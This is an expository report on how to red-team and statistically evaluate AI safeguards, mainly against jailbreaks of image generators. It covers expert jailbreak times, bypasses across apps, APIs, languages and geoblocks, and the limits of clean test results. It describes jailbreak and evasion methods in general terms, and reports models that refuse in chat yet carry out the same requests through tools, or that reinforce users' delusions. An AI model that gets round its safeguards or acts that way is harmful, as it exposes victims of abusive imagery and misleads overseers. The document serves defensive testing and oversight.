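Even a list of attacks that work can be a poor test, because the attacks were designed against an earlier defence and the developer may have trained the new one on the same or very similar prompts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on such tests can produce safeguards that fit a limited set of cases. An average score is also the wrong measure of what an attacker can do. If a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 listed prompts, it scores 99%, but a user who knows one of the other ten can use it every time. Attacks that adapt to a defence have broken defences that did well on fixed test sets. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

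For its leaderboard, the nonprofit FAR.AI searched more broadly, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a working one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost for those models above $14,200. The expert-guided attacks produced 385 of the 448 Grok jailbreaks, which a purely random search would have missed.

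GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean result in FAR.AI's tests, but the AI Security Institute found ways around its safeguards. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card says the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before releasing the model, so the two teams did not test quite the same safeguards. Another difference is that FAR.AI recombined public techniques, whereas the Institute's experts can invent new ones. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and does not claim that a model meeting it is secure.

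### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said they had found one for every system tested. The report also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on prohibited biology requests in the earlier system. Jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

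That figure compares only two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't show a general trend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the Institute's red team, says one model took about five hours to break for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric".

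More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, the Institute found that scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into their defences. A company that has worked hard to protect its model against questions about pathogens may have done little about sexual images. The Institute's figures for how long experts took to break safeguards don't cover such images, but experts took ten minutes on less protected subjects, so safeguards against sexual images may not be as strong as those for biology.

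In spring 2026 the Institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Like the seven hours needed in biology, this was less than a day's work for an expert. Because the two tests covered different fields, comparing their times can't show whether safeguards got stronger or weaker between them.

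Expert time also measures only how long the first discovery takes, not how quickly others could copy the method. It is therefore most informative when the method stays secret or the developer fixes the weakness quickly.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

A developer cannot tell from a number of hours alone whether a system is safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues work through an example of how to convert that number into an estimate of harm. They assume that earlier capability tests have shown that the unprotected model would help novices cause large-scale harm.

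Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they got answered in a given amount of time.

The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. During the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned. The developer then adds a time penalty to their result. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

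The next step is to estimate how much the safeguards slow down a real attacker. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and would make Q requests a day if nothing stood in the way. With safeguards, the project takes:

total time = r / Q + E(r)

Here E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, taken from the red team's curves. The attacker has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later, by which time many people would have given up. Expected harm is then:

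harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The average accounts for how long different attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer makes the same calculation for a world without the AI assistant, and the difference between the two results is the harm the assistant adds.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that requires 150 answers, and anyone who gets them all has a 1% chance of success. Without safeguards, an attacker making five requests a day needs 30 days. If 40 of the 100 would continue that long, about 0.4 attacks a year succeed. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days and only five people would continue for 90 days, the figure falls to 0.05. If 0.02 attacks a year would succeed without any AI, the assistant adds 0.38 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them.

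The developer can then compare the added harm with a limit it set beforehand. The safety case also needs evidence that novices using this route are the only serious danger, that the requests in the test resemble real ones, that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and that the safeguards will stay in place. In it, the developer promises to correct the system within a month if the estimated harm approaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month period by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the harm took three months to cross the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

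They describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that the assistant affects an attack only by changing how long it takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. It also considers only one assistant at a time, but Kaunismaa and colleagues found that individually harmless outputs from a protected model can make another model more capable, closing about 40% of the gap between that model and an unrestricted one.

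The argument works badly for abusive images. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. A user who learns a working prompt can make a picture of a classmate in a minute, so users could make a great many pictures if the developer took a month to correct the system. An image provider can still use the earlier parts of the argument, in which red-teamers measure the effort needed to get the first successful picture and the developer accounts for bans. But it would have to correct the system within hours or days.

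### After someone reports a bypass

A bypass report is useful only if the provider can reproduce the bypass and show that its fix works. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Davies explains that the AI Security Institute shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The Institute can't always check the fix. After it reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

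Blocking the exact prompt in a report is the easiest fix and the least useful. According to Penligent, OpenAI could reproduce and stop the attacks the Institute found in GPT-5.6, but the Institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones. A retest should therefore include variations the developer has not seen. It should also repeat a set of harmless requests, because a hurried fix may stop the attack by refusing many legitimate users.

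Safeguards can fail because of errors in the software around the classifier. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but they found that a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, so evaluators need to test the finished product as well as its parts.

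Providers that receive many jailbreak reports have to decide which to handle first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system gives each jailbreak 0 to 3 points for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

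This draft gives the most weight to how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' capabilities, and it awards no points for this if they can already get the same help elsewhere. That makes sense when the aim is to keep rare skills from spreading. It would be a poor rule for abusive images, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not another app would have made the picture. For an image generator, how easy the jailbreak is to find and use should count for more.

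Clymer and colleagues imagine a provider that retrains its model and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, pays people who report them and buys others on black markets. If these measures fail, it restricts access to the assistant. As a similar last resort, the provider of a hosted image editor can switch off edits to photographs of people until a fix works.

### Foreseeable circumvention as a test budget

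Recital 12 of the EU Regulation requires safeguards to take account of reasonably foreseeable circumvention, but it does not specify how hard a provider must try to defeat them. A provider could make this testable by basing its testers' time and resources on what a likely attacker would need. For a photo editor, that is little more than a free account and an evening.

The provider could start by testing plain requests and every publicly documented technique that needs no significant technical modification, alone and in combination. A large company could probably afford this, since FAR.AI's fairly broad search of one language model cost about $14,200. A two-person company might need a shared set of attacks or a cheaper testing service. Image generators would need their own attacks, because FAR.AI tested only requests about weapons and cybersecurity.

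People without special training could then each spend several hours trying to get a prohibited picture, adapting as they go. If many succeed, the provider can hardly claim that ordinary users would fail. Finally, a few experts with full knowledge of the safeguards could spend days looking for ways around them that the provider could not have foreseen but would have to block once they were reported.

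No testing budget can match the combined effort of a popular product's users. If 1,000 people each spend three hours trying to get around an image editor's safeguards, that is 3,000 hours, more than Anthropic's red team spent on its final system. A provider therefore has to keep testing after release and watch the places where people share methods that work.

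## Do safeguards hold across apps, APIs, languages and countries?

A user who gets a refusal from an app can repeat the request through an API, in another language or from another country, which takes less skill than inventing a jailbreak. A red team that tests only one of these settings can't rule out that the request would succeed in another.

### Why the route matters

Refusal training is built into a model's weights, but filters and system instructions belong to a particular product. A programmer who uses the API usually writes different instructions or none, and two companies that sell the same model can add different filters. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud service filters content by default for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and that OpenAI's own API lacks this filter.

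Whether a safeguard holds also depends on the form of the input. A text filter can catch a celebrity's name in a written request, but a user who uploads the celebrity's photograph doesn't need to type the name. The text may then be a short instruction about clothing, which looks harmless unless a safeguard checks the photograph and the text together.

A paid account may unlock functions, such as an adult mode, and often allows more attempts. If a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time, a free user with five attempts a day has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once that day, while a subscriber with 500 attempts has about a 99% chance. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a private copy of the model on their own examples. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as Che and colleagues' tampering tests showed, so a test of the standard model gives little assurance about these copies.

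Any company can host an open-weight model and choose its own filters. Hosts may also round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which can change how the model behaves. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts, and only Together AI disclosed how it had rounded each model's weights.

A provider can replace a model without changing its name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven providers that offer both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed exactly which version the chatbot was using. An outside tester who gets different answers from a provider's chatbot and its API therefore can't tell whether the weights, the instructions or the filters differ.

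### The same prompts through apps and APIs

The most detailed comparisons concern how chatbots treat vulnerable users, not how they handle requests for abusive images. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. It held 20-turn conversations in 14 scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using both the ChatGPT website and the API version that OpenAI provides for evaluating each model. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

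GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5's results differed less between the two, and were worse on the website. Testing only through the API would therefore have exaggerated the real improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The researchers had only 14 conversations for each model through the API and 14 on the website, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main findings held whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

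In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared speech with typing by giving chatbots from four companies a distressed person's account of an injury from a fight. They collected 30 replies from each chatbot's voice app, text app and an API. The table shows how many of the 30 replies told the person to seek medical care and how many asked about the person's safety or injuries.

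| Chatbot | Medical advice: API | Voice app | Text app | Safety question: API | Voice app | Text app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every chatbot gave medical advice less often in its voice app than in typed replies. Spoken replies were mostly shorter, but length can't fully explain the difference. GPT gave medical advice in 30 typed replies and 21 spoken ones, even though their median lengths were nearly the same.

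The absence of safety questions through the API is harder to interpret. For Gemini, GPT and Grok, the researchers tested a different model through the API than in the apps. Claude's API accepts no audio, so they sent it a transcript with measurements of the speaker's voice. The apps probably also had system instructions that the API tests lacked. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and a provider would need to know which one did before it could fix the problem. The results also come from a single story, so other situations might give a different pattern.

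Testing only the API may miss the worst case. Software can test an API thousands of times, while people may have to test an app by hand, but two studies give reasons to test the app itself. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) describes a pilot in which GPT-4o refused almost constantly through the API but very rarely on the ChatGPT website, perhaps because of the website's system instructions. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires and reports less hostility through the API, although one might expect apps to have stronger safety restrictions. Questionnaires are, however, a poor guide to conduct.

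For models that produce images, *UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes system blocks, which return an error or nothing, from refusals written by the model. The open-source models it tested showed neither blocks nor refusals. GPT-5 gave harmful results less often than Gemini 2.5, but mostly because it refused or the system blocked the request, rather than because it produced harmless images. GPT-5's score might therefore be much worse in an app or API where those safeguards are weaker.

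### Agents, hosts and resellers

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending an email or calling an image generator. A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes tests with 2,304 prompts in which models declined unsafe requests in chat but carried them out when they had a suitable tool. In the worst cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier teams that also found much weaker refusals in tool calls.

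*Behavior Beyond Text* looked for the cause inside five models. In four of them, the internal signal associated with refusing was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Artificially restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so something else was contributing. A chatbot that passes image requests to a separate generator may say it would not undress someone but still send the request, so asking the chatbot what it would do is not an adequate test.

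Unofficial resellers provide access to AI models through routes the developers never approved. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that sell access to well-known models, including to people in countries the developers don't serve. They tested 24 model listings from three of these services by comparing the answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven appeared to supply a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers, for example, answered much like a small open-weight model from another company. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, their method wrongly flagged 3% of accurate listings, so they would expect less than one false alarm among 24.

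The resellers' safety results differed from the official ones in both directions, so a test through a reseller is poor evidence about the official product. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI's API and 0.04 through one reseller. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better safeguards, because a less capable substitute model may give less useful answers.

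Hosts of open-weight models raise a similar problem, even when they operate openly. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a host the same request many times and checking whether the spread of answers matches what the model should give. This can reveal a changed model, but the evaluator still has to test each host's filters separately.

### What the joint tests found about languages

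Government AI safety institutes have jointly tested safeguards in several languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises by their international network: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. The paper reports finding no later exercise, so the results are for models that are now old.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, though some languages had only part of it. On average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

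Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results. Privacy was an exception, with English doing worse than the best other language by about eight percentage points for one model and about 14 for the other. The smaller gap could be partly chance, because eight points on 148 privacy prompts is about a dozen answers, and the institutes ran most of the tests only once.

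Both models did worst when the prompts contained an attack, such as an instruction to ignore earlier rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. But the attack prompts also made different requests from the plain ones, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the attack alone. A benchmark could isolate that effect by testing the same request with and without an attack in every language.

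Language may affect image generators differently. A filter that checks the finished image should work equally well whatever language the user typed, while a filter that checks the prompt may miss words that were rare in its training data. A large gap between languages would therefore suggest a weakness in the safeguards that check text. But a generator that handles a language poorly may also produce the wrong image, and a tester could mistake that for a working safeguard.

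Grading is less reliable in some languages too. Vij and colleagues compared the human judgements with a language model's, and the two differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The model often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

Translation can also change what a test measures. The Canadian annotators of the Cantonese answers noticed that a request to copy T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer broke copyright in Canada, where it had expired. People speak Cantonese under several legal systems, so a tester who treats it as a stand-in for one country would miss such differences. Testers therefore need to vary language and country separately.

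*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Only one of them did better in English than in the other languages.

These pass rates are far below those in the earlier exercise, but they don't mean the agents did harm in every task they failed. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. Some errors in translating the software tools also broke them. A broken tool can make an agent look unsafe under one scoring rule and safe under another, so evaluators should report harmful actions separately from technical failures.

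### When one tier is meant to do more

Some safeguards deliberately treat users differently. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that refuse advanced cybersecurity requests, and limited its strongest cyber functions to selected users. Anthropic had made a similar division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Selected users are meant to get more help, so a tester would find a fault if an ordinary user could get the same help.

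The identity check therefore becomes a safeguard that needs its own red team. With the provider's permission, testers can apply with false employers or borrowed documents, or try to get in with accounts bought from approved users. If 20 impostors apply, a check that stops 95% of them would still admit one, who could share the access with others. The provider should also measure how many genuine security researchers the check rejects.

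Testers also need to check whether unapproved users can reach restricted functions. They can send restricted requests from an ordinary account on every surface, since a new app may not check the account's status correctly. They can also start a conversation from an approved account and continue it from an ordinary one. Unapproved users might also gain access through an approved company's chatbot, if the company opens it to customers OpenAI never checked. Testers should also have their own approval withdrawn and measure how long the restricted functions keep working on each surface.

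Image services have the same problem when they reserve sexual content for adults. Ofcom found that accounts without proof of age could sometimes see restricted pornography on X, which is a leak between tiers. Proof of age also doesn't establish that the person in an uploaded photograph has consented, so an adult tier needs the same protection against non-consensual images as every other tier.

### For and against geoblocking

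Just Security argues that X should have applied its limits on Grok worldwide instead of relying on geoblocking, which restricts users based on where they appear to be. The harm falls on the person in the picture, who may live elsewhere, and copies can cross borders within minutes. Users inside the blocked country can also disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad.

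The case for geoblocking is that laws differ between countries. A nude picture of an invented adult may be lawful in one country and illegal in another, so a provider that applied the strictest rule everywhere would deny many users something their own law allows. Just Security also concedes that geoblocking reduces how many pictures people make in the blocked country. This could matter a lot when the abusers are classmates or colleagues, because they usually live in the same country as the victim and many won't bother with a VPN.

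Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to produce nude pictures of women in one country, 800 of them from inside it. If a fifth of the local attempts come from users who hide their location, a geoblock stops 640 attempts and misses 360. Only the provider's other safeguards, if any, can stop those. For non-consensual images and CSAM, a worldwide safeguard is better, because the harm to the victim doesn't depend on where the user is. Geoblocking makes more sense as an addition for content whose legality varies by country.

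Outside tests of Grok were hard to interpret because X did not specify where its geoblock applied. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, tested Grok in the United States on 16 January 2026, just after X announced its restrictions. According to NCOSE's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, Grok would still put people in bikinis in both its own app and the X app. The group doesn't report how many attempts it made. Its result could mean that the filter was failing to block some requests, that X had not finished introducing it, or that the United States was exempt from part of it.

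A tester could tell these apart with a published list of countries. The tests should use real connections in each country as well as VPNs, because a provider may recognise common VPN addresses and treat them differently. They should also include conflicting signals, such as a connection from the United States to a British account with a British bank card.

### Designing the test matrix

A provider needs a very large number of tests to cover all these differences. Suppose an image service has the following settings.

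| Factor | Examples | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Website, phone app, social network bot, API, outside host, agent | 6 |
| Language | Widely spoken and less common languages | 10 |
| Country | Places with and without a geoblock | 5 |
| Account | Free, paid, specially approved | 3 |
| Input | Typed text, uploaded photograph, speech | 3 |

The number of combinations is:

6 × 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 2,700

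If the provider tried 50 requests ten times each in every combination, it would make 1.35 million attempts. Testing only one combination, such as typed English on the website, would take far fewer attempts but would miss most of the differences described above. Changing one factor at a time would miss faults that appear only when two settings are combined, such as an app whose filter doesn't work in Korean.

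Software testers use covering arrays for this problem. The simplest useful kind, called pairwise, is a list of tests in which every setting of each factor is paired with every setting of every other factor at least once. Testers use this method because they expect most faults to depend on one setting or a combination of two.

In this example there are 275 pairs of settings to cover, and each test covers ten of them, because five factors form ten pairs. The list needs at least 60 tests, not the 28 you would get by dividing 275 by ten, because each of the ten languages must be tested on each of the six surfaces and a single test can cover only one of those 60 pairs.

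Sixty are also enough. The provider can number the settings of each factor from 0, run one test for every combination of language and surface, and choose the remaining settings by division:

country = remainder of (language + surface) ÷ 5

account = remainder of (language + surface) ÷ 3

input = remainder of (language + 2 × surface) ÷ 3

For example, language 7 on surface 4 is paired with country 1, account 2 and input 0. With 50 requests and ten attempts at each, the list takes 30,000 attempts, about 2% of the full number. The requests should include plain ones and known ways around the safeguards, within the budget the provider has set for its imagined attacker.

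### What pairwise coverage misses

Pairwise coverage can miss faults that need three settings at once. Suppose a filter fails only when someone uploads a photograph in the phone app and types the instruction in Swahili. The list contains exactly one test in Swahili on the phone app, and that test uses one of the three forms of input. If the fault is equally likely to involve any of the three, the provider has a one-in-three chance of finding it. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 300 tests, because surface, language and country alone have 300 combinations.

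A safeguard can also hide other faults. If one country has a complete geoblock, all 12 tests assigned to it will end in a block. The list pairs each language with each surface only once, so the provider would learn nothing about how 12 of the 60 language-surface pairs behave without the geoblock. The provider should repeat those tests from a country where the function is available.

Some combinations can't exist, such as speech on a surface that accepts only text. Deleting those tests would lose other pairs that they covered, so the provider has to build a new list that leaves out the impossible combinations but still covers those pairs. It should then add tests for specific combinations, particularly the most popular ones and any in which users have reported abuse. The provider of a photo editor should probably test an uploaded photograph with every combination of surface and language, which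 raises the minimum number of tests for that form of input alone to 60.

When a safeguard fails a test, the list of settings doesn't show which one is responsible. A tester can find out by repeating the test and changing one setting at a time. If the safeguard also fails in English but holds on the website, the phone app is a more likely cause than the language.

### When to test again

A provider knows when it changes its product, so it can decide beforehand which changes call for a new test. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when a change significantly alters a model's capabilities or its refusals on a fixed set of requests. The provider would have to update its documentation after a measurable shift in other behaviour, and disclose any change to a filter, system instruction or tool. Disclosure alone seems too little for an image generator, because a mistake in a filter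 can let through thousands of pictures on the first day.

The test list helps to keep retesting affordable. After changing a filter on one surface, the provider can repeat the ten tests on that surface, which together cover every pair that includes it. A new version of a model behind all six surfaces calls for all 60. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, which makes versions comparable, and on a fresh set, which shows whether the results extend to unfamiliar requests. It also offers a simple measure of change:

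D = requests whose outcome changed ÷ all requests in the fixed set

An outcome here is a category, such as answering or refusing. Suppose the old and new versions of a system each refuse 900 of 1,000 forbidden requests, but the new one answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is the same, but D is 6% because 60 outcomes changed. The provider should inspect the 30 new failures, since one of them may be a request that many users make. D doesn't measure changes within a category, such as when both versions return a picture but the new version's picture is more explicit.

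Chance also affects D. If a system answers each forbidden request 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will give different outcomes for about 18% of the requests. The provider should therefore run the old version twice to see how much D varies without any update.

Outsiders often have to detect model updates themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports more than four months of hourly checks on 189 API endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests for a particular model. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to possible words and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. Two providers they contacted declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and costs about one-thirtieth as much as the next-best method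 of that kind.

These methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether its safeguards have weakened. Kirgis and colleagues' comparison shows how large a change can be. In August 2025 the GPT-5 API version showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in conversations about delusions, and in October the proportions were roughly reversed. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so small differences in procedure may have contributed. Monitoring an API can't reveal a new filter in an app, so outside testers also need to repeat a few safeguard tests on each app and API.

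Companies that build products on somebody else's model have the same problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets set safety and performance standards. This works only if the company can stay on the old version in the meantime. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of nine providers documented a way to request a fixed version of a model, though the filters around that version may still change.

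Providers' terms can also discourage outsiders from checking. Six of the nine restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad rules against using the service to compete. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research and auditing, perhaps only if testers explain their methods and notify the provider.

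## How much does a clean test result prove?

A provider may make thousands of attempts across its apps and languages without getting a single prohibited picture, and the failure rate could still be above zero. The provider can use statistics to put an upper limit on the rate, but only if the attempts are independent and resemble what users will do.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of producing prohibited material. The chance that n independent attempts all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

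(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 3,000 clean attempts the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If users then make a million such requests, they could get up to 1,000 prohibited pictures. To lower that limit to ten, the provider would need 300,000 clean attempts.

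The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% describes how often the method catches a bad system. If a regulator makes 3,000 attempts on each of 100 apps, and every app fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, about five of the apps will still get a clean result. A regulator that wants 99% confidence has to replace the 3 in the formula with 4.6.

### What persistent users can get

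The formula given earlier for k repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also applies to users. At a failure rate of 0.001, a user has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. By the rule of three, a provider that made 3,000 clean attempts can't rule out a failure rate of 0.001 with 95% confidence, so it can't rule out that an equally persistent user would have a 95% chance of success.

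To guard against persistent users, a provider has to make far more test attempts than any one user would. For example, it might want a user who makes 100 attempts to have at most a 1% chance of success. The safeguards must then fail on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 attempts. Showing this takes about 30,000 test attempts without a failure, which is 300 times as many as the user makes.

### Why real tests prove less

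The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but test prompts often resemble one another. A provider might write 30 prompts and run each one 100 times. If a prompt either always works or never works, the repetitions add nothing, and the provider has only 30 independent results. They leave open that about 10% of such prompts work. Survey statisticians use a formula for cases in between:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

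Here m is the number of attempts per prompt and r is the correlation between attempts with the same prompt, from 0 for none to 1 for identical outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 attempts give as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. A clean test gives no information about r, because it has no failures that could cluster. The provider has to take r from earlier tests that found failures, or assume a cautious value.

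Account rules can also make attempts depend on each other. If a service quietly restricts an account after ten forbidden requests, the next 290 attempts from that account mostly test the restriction rather than what a new user would get.

Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. Imagine that ordinary forbidden requests succeed once in 10,000 attempts, while a wording from a forum succeeds 20% of the time. If only 1% of attempts use the forum wording, a million attempts produce about 2,100 pictures instead of 100. A provider that tested only ordinary requests could measure their success rate perfectly and still underestimate the total by a factor of 21.

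Finally, the limit applies only to the version the provider tested. A provider that changes its filter every week and makes 500 attempts on each version has 3,000 results after six weeks, but only 500 of them are for the current filter. If all 500 are clean, the upper limit for that filter is 0.6%.

### When the grader makes mistakes

In a large test, a classifier usually decides whether each output is prohibited, and even a good one misses some cases. Random misses have little effect on the rule of three. If the classifier misses 5% of failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3.2/n.

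A grader's misses are rarely random, however. Suppose a provider generates 100,000 pictures and 200 of them are prohibited. Its grader, which has a false-negative rate of 5%, catches 190 and misses ten, perhaps because those ten show nudity through transparent fabric. The provider studies the 190 and fixes the safeguards that let them through. It then generates another 100,000 pictures, and the grader flags none of them.

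By the rule of three, the failure rate should now be below 3 in 100,000, but the true rate is more than three times that, because the provider fixed only the failures the grader could recognise and about ten prohibited pictures remain. The grader's false-negative rate was 5% on the original failures and is now 100% on those that are left. More testing with the same grader would lower the reported limit further without finding any of them.

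The same problem arises when a provider uses one classifier as both its output filter and its grader. Any prohibited picture that gets past the filter will also get past the grader, so the test will look clean however bad the filter is.

Checking a few of the supposedly harmless pictures by hand gives only limited assurance. If reviewers look at 300 of the 100,000 pictures at random and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the pictures, or 1,000, could still be prohibited. A better method is to give the grader known examples, such as pictures made with consenting adults, and count how many it misses. The examples need to be varied and numerous. A grader that catches all 60 examples could still miss 5% of similar pictures.

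### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

Recording each result as only yes or no loses information, because two queries that both fail to produce an unwanted behaviour in a test may have very different chances of producing it later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

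They then convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, predicts that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the much larger number of queries they expect once the system is in use.

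For example, suppose the top 1% of queries in a test each have at least a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of success, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it does so again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the best query in 10,000 would succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

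The researchers tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their main experiments on this question, the figure was 72%.

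The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, though many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors were minor. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

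The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries. This chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is more than 99%.

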